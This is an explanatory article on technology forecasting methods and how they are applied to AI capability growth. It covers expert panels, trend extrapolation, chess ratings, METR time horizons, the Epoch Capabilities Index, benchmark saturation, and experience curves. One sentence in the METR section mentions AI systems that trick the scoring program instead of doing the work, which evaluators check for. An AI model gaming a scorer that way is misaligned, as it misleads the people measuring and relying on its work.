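# Technology Forecasting Methods and AI Capability Growth

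## What is technology forecasting?

Technology forecasting uses a stated method to predict a technology's future performance, cost or arrival date. Armed forces use it to choose which weapons to develop, and companies use it to choose which research to fund. Researchers have also used the same methods to estimate what future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and when.

The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a US survey of the field, defines technology forecasting more broadly, to include how fast people adopt a technology once it exists. Capability and adoption can grow at very different rates. An aircraft maker may be able to predict its next engine's fuel consumption closely but have little idea how many airlines will buy it. Forecasters still apply methods from one to the other, and several of the curves they now fit to AI capability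 were first used to describe how products spread through a market.

A complete forecast includes a quantity, a date, a probability and a method. "Computers will soon beat the best human chess players" lacks all four. A complete version written in 1990 might have read, "By the end of 1997, with a probability of 50%, a computer will beat the reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed, because the strength of chess programs has risen by a steady amount each year since the 1960s." Anyone could check in January 1998 whether this had happened. The probability distinguishes a near-certainty from a hunch, and the stated method lets others repeat the work and find the assumption that failed. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, similarly say that the target, meaning the thing being predicted, should be specified well enough that nobody can dispute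 afterwards whether it came about.

The National Academies survey argues that a forecast succeeds if the decision it informs turns out better than it would have without the forecast. The survey prefers this test to accuracy because the purpose of a forecast is to help someone decide, and nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. The test is reasonable for a planner but hard to use for evaluating methods, because nobody sees the decision that people would have made otherwise. Studies that compare methods therefore mostly measure error.

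### From air force planning to corporate planning

People made technology forecasts for decades before the Second World War, but the field became a discipline only after the war, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. In 1945 a committee led by the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces. The committee surveyed the results of wartime research and suggested what to work on next, relying on the pooled opinion of its members.

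When a group makes a forecast by meeting face to face, a forceful member can sway the others, irrelevant talk can affect the result, and members tend to conform to one view. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began in the late 1940s as an adviser to the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method to address these problems. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

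Many companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s. It suited operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that grew out of wartime planning and deals with decisions such as how to schedule a factory or route a fleet. Business schools taught forecasting as part of research management. Cheaper computers then let forecasters work with larger data sets, which favoured statistical methods over expert panels. Forecasting researchers were late to study AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted in 2020 that few broad studies of AI had appeared in the field's leading journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

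### The families of method

Alan Porter and Frederick Rossini sorted the hundreds of forecasting techniques into five families in 1987, and *Technology Forecasting Methods*, a section of the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, still uses their scheme:

- Monitoring is the systematic collection of data about a technology. It yields no forecast by itself, as the textbook concedes, but the other four families depend on it.
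- Expert opinion covers everything from one specialist's hunch to a structured survey of hundreds.
- Trend extrapolation means fitting a line or curve to past measurements and extending it into the future.
- Modelling means writing down what drives a technology, such as spending or the number of researchers, and calculating the result.
- Scenarios are worked-out descriptions of several possible futures, which planners use to test a decision against more than one of them.

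The families of forecasting methods overlap. For example, the National Academies survey classifies reasoning by analogy, which predicts the spread of one technology from the history of a similar one, as extrapolation, while the textbook leaves its classification uncertain. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of trend extrapolation, reports that the field has no generally accepted best method, since the choice depends on the available data and experts and on what the user needs. The usual advice is to use at least two approaches to a question.

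Forecasts can also be either exploratory or normative, regardless of family. An exploratory forecast ("extrapolative" in the textbook) works forward from the present, while a normative forecast works back from a goal to the developments that would have to come first. If an air force wants an aircraft with twice the range by 2045, a normative forecast might give the year by which engineers would need a lighter engine.

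Moore's law began as an exploratory forecast and later became an industry target. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several properties of computer chips, found that the number of transistors per chip followed a smooth curve, and extended that curve into the future. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, the forecast did so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into its official roadmap, and chip makers then worked to meet it. Some of its later accuracy must therefore come from their efforts, so the record of Moore's law overstates how well extrapolation alone can predict.

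### Exponential growth and how to test a fitted line

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The series 10, 20, 40, 80 doubles each year, so its doubling time is one year. In symbols, a quantity that starts at y₀ and has doubling time d reaches

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

after time t. Growth of about 41% a year gives a doubling time of two years, because 1.41 × 1.41 is roughly 2. Small differences in doubling time add up quickly: over ten years, a two-year doubling time multiplies a quantity by 32 and a one-year doubling time by 1,024.

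On an ordinary graph this series bends upward ever more steeply, which makes it hard to judge by eye. A logarithmic scale solves the problem by giving equal distances to equal ratios, so that the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 40 to 80. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of the formula above shows why the curve straightens:

log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/d

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. To find a doubling time, a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data and reads off the slope. Forecasters usually fit the line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points.

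Real measurements scatter around a trend line. Suppose a technology scores 10, 22, 38 and 84 in four successive years. The table shows these scores beside two lines, one fitted to all four scores and the other to only the first three.

| Year | Measured | Line through years 0–3 | Line through years 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 22 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 38 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 84 | 81.9 | 77.1 (forecast) |
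| 4 | not yet known | 164 (forecast) | 150 (forecast) |

The line fitted to all four points has a doubling time of almost exactly one year and comes within about 8% of each point. This is an in-sample result, because it tests the line on the same data used to fit it. A sufficiently flexible curve can pass through every past point and still forecast badly. An out-of-sample test uses data that were not used in the fit, and the purest kind is to publish the forecast of 164 and compare it with the actual value a year later.

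Forecasters can test a method without waiting for new results by running a hindcast. They fit the line using only data available at some past date, then compare its forecast with what followed. The last column does this for year 3, where the forecast is 77 and the true score was 84, an error of about 8%. A single comparison proves little, and serious studies run hundreds, over many technologies and starting dates. One weakness of hindcasts is that the person who picks the method already knows what happened.

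Growth also has to stop eventually. An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. It stops getting steeper at the inflection point. Early on, an S-curve is almost impossible to distinguish from an exponential. With a ceiling of 1,000, a common S-curve runs 10, 20, 39, 75, while the exponential runs 10, 20, 40, 80. At the fourth point they differ by about 6%, which is less than the scatter in the table, even though the exponential will pass the S-curve's ceiling within a few years.

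### An early AI case: chess

Chess provided one of the first long series of measurements of an AI capability and one of the first well-known failed forecasts of one. In 1957, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, told the Operations Research Society of America that a computer would be chess champion before 1967 (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, *Deep Blue System Overview*), but this took three decades longer than he predicted.

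Later forecasters had a measured trend, which Simon lacked. The Elo system rates chess players from their game results, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the share of points the stronger player should expect to win. An average club player is rated about 1500, and players of national standard are rated above 2000. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), a history of computer chess, the best programs rose in a nearly straight line from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011, or some 37 points a year. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a study by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI progress, finds the same regularity in a separate rating list for 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled only four years of normal progress, and it came when the testers introduced faster computers and a strong new program at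 the same time.

The line has a plausible explanation. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* describes an experiment in which looking one ply further ahead (a ply is a move by one side) added about 200 rating points on average. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions a program must examine by a roughly constant factor. Computing speed was growing exponentially, so programs gained plies, and therefore rating points, at a steady pace.

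Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used this in the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig plotted the rating of the best chess program from 1965 onward, extended the trend, and predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov, the human champion, in 1997. In May of that year, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½, the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a machine under standard tournament time controls.

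Specialists can predict a milestone less accurately than someone who extrapolates a trend. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, the chess writer David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the world champion. According to a 2013 essay on predicting AI by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one named 1997, the correct year, thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, twenty-eight named years after 1997, and one answered "never". Eleven of the late guesses were for 2010 or beyond. The participants built chess programs and had access to two decades of steadily rising ratings. Around the same time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated that trend in a 1990 book and was almost exactly right.

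The forecast succeeded, but Russell and Norvig were predicting only two years ahead from thirty years of data, which is an easy case for extrapolation. A six-game match is also a noisy measure of which player is stronger. After the match, Levy (1997) compared past predictions with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions that programs searched per second and one from the yearly gain in playing strength. He placed Deep Blue among the top four players in the world, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but not clearly above them.

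Ratings suggest that machines passed the best human chess player later than Deep Blue's 1997 win. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 against 2851 for the best human. That date is probably too late, since the list covers programs on ordinary computers and Deep Blue ran on custom chips. A straight line from a rating of 1500 in 1965 to 3200 in 2011 passes 2851 in about 2001. So even on this unusually clean curve, the date varies by up to nine years depending on the test.

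### Why AI is a hard case

Chess had a unit of measurement, a long record and an obvious end point, but AI as a whole has no natural unit of capability. An engineer can state an engine's power in watts, but no such scale covers the ability to write software, diagnose illness and hold a conversation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the difficulty of measuring progress among the main obstacles to forecasting it. Researchers can count the share of human abilities that machines match, but according to the MIRI essay, nobody knows how to divide up those abilities or how much weight each deserves. Forecasters therefore rely on indirect measures, either scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) or the length of the tasks that a system can complete.

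A proxy measure can rise steadily without showing what a given level means in practice. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that extending a steady trend by a year or two often works, but that people usually want to know what level will bring some important change in the world, which the trend doesn't show. In chess, that level was the champion's rating. Still, performance is probably easier to forecast than the methods that will achieve it. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, argued that over long periods capabilities are easier to predict than the technical solutions behind them, because the economic incentives are tied to the capability.

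The data series are also short. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of ratings on one scale, but large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, date from the late 2010s. Many of their benchmarks stop being informative within a few years because the best systems approach full marks. The National Academies survey advises forecasters to use data that are complete and current, particularly in fast-moving fields such as information technology. These requirements conflict for AI because a longer series includes older systems built on different principles, while a series limited to recent systems may have only a handful of points.

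Finally, AI can take part in its own development. Extrapolation assumes that the drivers of past progress will carry on much as before, and the National Academies survey warns that it becomes unreliable when those drivers change substantially. An AI system that writes code and runs experiments can speed up work on its successor, whereas a better jet engine does little to help engineers design the next one. This feedback could make AI capability grow faster than its past trend. The MIRI essay lists pressures that could slow growth, including an end to falling computing prices and the chance that each advance takes more effort than the last. A line fitted to past scores can't show which of these effects will be stronger.

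## How can AI capability be measured over time?

Trend extrapolation needs a quantity that means the same thing throughout the trend. Chess ratings came close, since a 100-point lead implied the same expected result in 1965 as in 1995. AI benchmarks don't last long enough to provide such a quantity, so forecasters have had to build other measures.

Two such measures now dominate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index.

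### Why benchmark scores run out

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right, so it can't go above 100%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, the best system scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too high for it to distinguish between them. Even a far stronger successor could gain at most 2.4 points. A straight line through the two scores would pass 100% within two weeks of the second one.

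Scores near zero also carry little information. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was substantially more capable. A benchmark therefore measures progress only while systems score in the middle of its range. Its scores tend to follow an S-curve over time even if underlying ability grows steadily, so a flattening score is poor evidence that AI progress is slowing.

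*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but a score of 30% on the new test can't be compared directly with 95% on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates how this limits forecasts. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

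### Composite scores of the state of the art

Engineers had a related measurement problem long before AI benchmarks existed. A new jet engine may produce more thrust than an older one but weigh more or burn more fuel, so a forecaster has to combine thrust, weight and fuel consumption into one measure to draw a single trend line.

A hedonic regression estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a product, such as a car's horsepower, and uses those amounts as weights. Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson of RAND adapted this method to military technology in *Measuring Technological Change* (1973), a study of aircraft turbine engines. They replaced price with time, fitting an equation that predicted when an engine would pass its qualification test from characteristics such as its thrust, weight, fuel consumption and turbine temperature. If the equation predicts 1960 for an engine that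 qualified in 1957, the engine was three years ahead of the trend.

Theodore Gordon and T. R. Munson proposed a more general score in *A Proposed Convention for Measuring the State of the Art of Products or Processes* (1981). In its simplest form, the forecaster divides each characteristic by a reference value, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × (P₁/R₁) + w₂ × (P₂/R₂) + …

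Here P is the product's value on a characteristic, R is the reference value and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose a computer has twice the reference speed and three times the reference memory. If speed has a weight of 0.6 and memory 0.4, the computer scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. With the weights reversed, it scores 2.6. The choice of weights matters more when characteristics improve at very different rates. A formula can also miss progress altogether if users start to value something it leaves out, such as portability.

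Size and training compute describe what went into an AI model, not how well it performs tasks. METR and Epoch therefore both start from records of which tasks a system can do, but they use different methods to decide which tasks are harder.

### How METR constructs a time horizon

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The Lexile Framework, a precedent from education, ties a reader's ability to an external scale of text difficulty.

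Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the measure that METR adopted in January 2026, is built on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. Training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberately misleading inputs takes about four hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

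METR then times paid professionals as they attempt the tasks. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people succeed in 60, 90 and 180 minutes, the task's human time is the cube root of 60 × 90 × 180, or about 99 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

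The AI system gets the same instructions, along with software tools, and makes six independent attempts at each task. Staff review suspicious runs to check whether the system tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. The time the system takes isn't part of the calculation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

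The last step is a logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to a set of successes and failures. If p is the probability that the system completes a task with human time t, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the system is, and β sets how sharply its success falls each time the task length doubles. A computer searches for the values of α and β that best match the recorded results. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. It weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks (METR, 2026).

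Suppose the fit for some system gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. The predicted success rates are then:

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Log odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |

At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is the t for which α = β log₂ t. That gives log₂ t = 4.2/0.6 = 7, and t = 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, with a logarithm of 1.386, so log₂ t = (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 = 4.69 and t is about 26 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore about five times the 80% horizon, which is realistic because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports roughly the same ratio.

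When an AI system has a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, it still consistently succeeds or consistently fails at most of them. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Running a system several times on one task therefore adds much less information than trying it on new tasks.

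METR estimates the uncertainty in a model's time horizon by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts with replacement, refits the curve each time, and records how much the horizon changes. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

A model's estimated time horizon also depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals. Still, a change of tasks can account for part of the difference between two published horizons. This affects comparisons with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't run them on the new set and kept its old estimates.

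### Unrealistic tasks and few human testers

In *Against the METR graph*, the essayist Nathan Witkin argues that time horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. One of his reasons is that the tasks are contrived, which he supports with METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. A program scores every answer, which rules out tasks that require judging what a good result would be. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

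METR largely agrees. Its researchers found that AI systems did worse on messier, less structured tasks. They later found that performance dropped substantially when they judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. METR says on its time-horizon page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project could finish in two hours. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

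METR also says that horizons in other fields have grown exponentially, though from different starting levels. If so, the software tasks could still show the pace of improvement, even if they give the wrong level for other work. That defence is weaker in fields where longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI, because a time horizon has little meaning there. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

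Witkin's other main complaint is that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses doubts about their competence but does little to address the small sample size. METR also says its human times are probably too long, since the testers knew less about each task than someone who does similar work in their job.

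How much these errors matter depends on whether they change with task length. If every human time were double its true value, every time horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the times for long tasks were too high, progress would look faster than it was. METR has the least evidence for these long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but people had been timed completing only five of them, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

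### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method similar to item-response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who have taken different tests, and it doesn't require timing humans. Item-response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. It estimates them together because answering a hard question suggests high ability, while a question that able people miss is likely to be hard.

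Ho and colleagues applied this to AI models and whole benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is a slope that describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, with σ(0) = 0.5. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%.

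Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, P has a capability of 2, and its 50% score means the hard benchmark also has a difficulty of 2. Model Q was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. Model R was tested only on the hard one and scored 73%. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, R's capability is 1 above that benchmark's difficulty, or 3. The method therefore places R three units above Q, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

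The real fit works the same way with far more data. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer because those would be poorly connected to the others. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares. The fit did not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line over time, which makes the index attractive for extrapolation.

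The unit has no meaning outside this scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix the scale arbitrarily, by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch's published index uses larger numbers for readability. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A reader can't tell from these scores what a model scoring 180 would be able to do.

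Ho and colleagues tried to supply a meaning by converting capabilities into time horizons. They matched the two for models that had both and obtained

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With the horizon in minutes, GPT-4's capability converts to just under four minutes and GPT-5's to about three hours, close to METR's estimates. The conversion makes the index easier to interpret, but it brings in every weakness of METR's task set.

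Reducing a model to one number also discards information, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Claude models scored higher on a software benchmark, and lower on one that involves images, than their overall capability predicted. The ranking of frontier models can also differ by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's separate index for mathematics, but scored 164 on the one for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

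Zhu used a public leaderboard to test whether a single number can summarize AI capability. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, one factor accounted for most of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it was the only factor worth keeping by standard statistical rules. But three factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. A single index is therefore a reasonable summary of general progress, but a forecaster interested in one kind of work can do better with more detail. Even the highest scores don't guarantee competence in a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

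### Does each tenfold rise mean the same improvement?

One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the temperature scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like this, so claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, partly reflect the choice of scale. For example, readers of the logarithmic chart of time horizons may assume that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is as much progress as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

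Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026. METR's formula requires difficulty to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that can take any rising shape:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

All 26 AI systems share the same f, so every system's results help determine the shape of f. In a more elaborate version, each of the 228 tasks also has its own difficulty, which the method estimates from all the systems' results on that task.

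The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so between those lengths a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for an AI system. Once a system can just manage the three-minute tasks, a small further gain in ability will let it do many of the 30-minute tasks, and its horizon will rise sharply. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that this tenfold increase is much easier than the next one, from 30 minutes to five hours, where the curve is steeper.

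To check that the flexible curve wasn't merely fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Both of their versions had better average scores than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. Some of their revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincided.

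Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the fit doesn't use release dates, so they can't have produced that growth. They also plotted each system's estimated ability α without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's line therefore seems to work well as a chart of general ability at software tasks, although its labels in minutes are misleading in the flat stretch.

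This problem affects forecasts more than descriptions of the past. Extending the line to tasks that take a month or a year assumes that difficulty will keep rising with human time as it did between 30 minutes and a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect this. Horizons could shoot up with little improvement in ability if there is another range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises, or stall while ability keeps growing if there is a range over which it rises steeply.

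### Where the measure ran out

A fixed set of tasks can measure time horizons only up to a certain length, though horizons have no upper limit in principle. To estimate the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. Once a system completes many of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this happened with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter described the enlarged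 task set as "nearly saturated".

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the last point on the chart, exceeded the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and published the result in May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimated time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is about six and a half times the bottom, or nearly three doublings. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It said the tasks could still show whether a much more capable model was better than existing ones, but that results in this range weren't robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

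Adding longer tasks is expensive. Timing four people on a 16-hour task takes 64 hours of skilled work, and timing someone on a task of several months would take longer than many AI models stay at the frontier. METR has since used several other measures.

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which compares what AI and people can achieve for the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR applied the idea to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and looked for the budget at which human work started to give better value. Its estimates of that budget ranged from $0 to $3,300. The method avoids a pass-or-fail score and counts the cost of computing, but this test covers only one task, and the human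 figure is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and on another AI model's estimates.

For an assessment of Anthropic published in early November 2026, METR turned to a benchmark index to track the company's progress. It used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. An index can include new and harder benchmarks without anyone having to time people on the tasks, so it can continue past the point where METR's task set failed, but its units mean nothing by themselves.

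METR updated its work on time horizons on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Such grading can cover work that no program can score, but it depends on the opinions of a few experts. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain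 difficult to establish.

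## How does trend extrapolation work, and how large are its errors?

Between 1956 and 2013, the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 to $0.82 per watt. Over roughly the same period, electricity from US nuclear plants became two to three times more expensive, and the price of coal rose and fell with no long-term trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) imagine a sceptic who asks why these trends should continue, since coal might become cheap over the next 20 years and solar panels might become expensive again.

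Researchers have run thousands of hindcasts to measure how quickly extrapolation errors grow. They could do this because companies and governments have recorded the costs of dozens of products for decades. Most AI measures have much shorter records, so most of what forecasters know about these errors comes from products such as plastics, solar panels and memory chips.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

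Forecasting researchers now use "Moore's law" not only for transistor counts but for the general claim that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

c(t) = c₀ × e^(−at)

Here c₀ is the starting cost, a is the yearly rate of decline and e is about 2.718. The cost halves every 0.693/a years, so a rate of 0.1 gives a halving time of about seven years.

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. In Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

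c = B × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production and B and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate that w is 0.38, which means a 23% fall in price per doubling.

The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing. If that is right, a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. Under Moore's law, the cost falls over time regardless of how much anyone buys.

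The two laws are nevertheless hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(gt). Solving this for t and putting the result into Moore's law gives

c = c₀ × (x/A)^(−a/g)

This is Wright's law with w = a/g, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Solar panels fit this relation closely. Their cumulative production grew at a rate of g = 0.318 a year and w was 0.380, so Wright's law implies that their price fell at a rate of 0.318 × 0.380 = 0.1208 a year. Lafond and colleagues directly measured a rate of 0.1213.

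Interruptions in production could help distinguish between the two laws. If factories closed for a year, costs should stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's. But such interruptions barely affect cumulative production, because one year's output is a small part of everything ever made. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. When production grows by about 10% a year, the yearly fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production are less than a quarter as large as those in the growth of production itself.

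### Which law forecasts better?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared how well six laws predicted the costs of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's rule that cost depends on the current year's output, and two combinations of these. They ran hindcasts of each law from every possible starting year.

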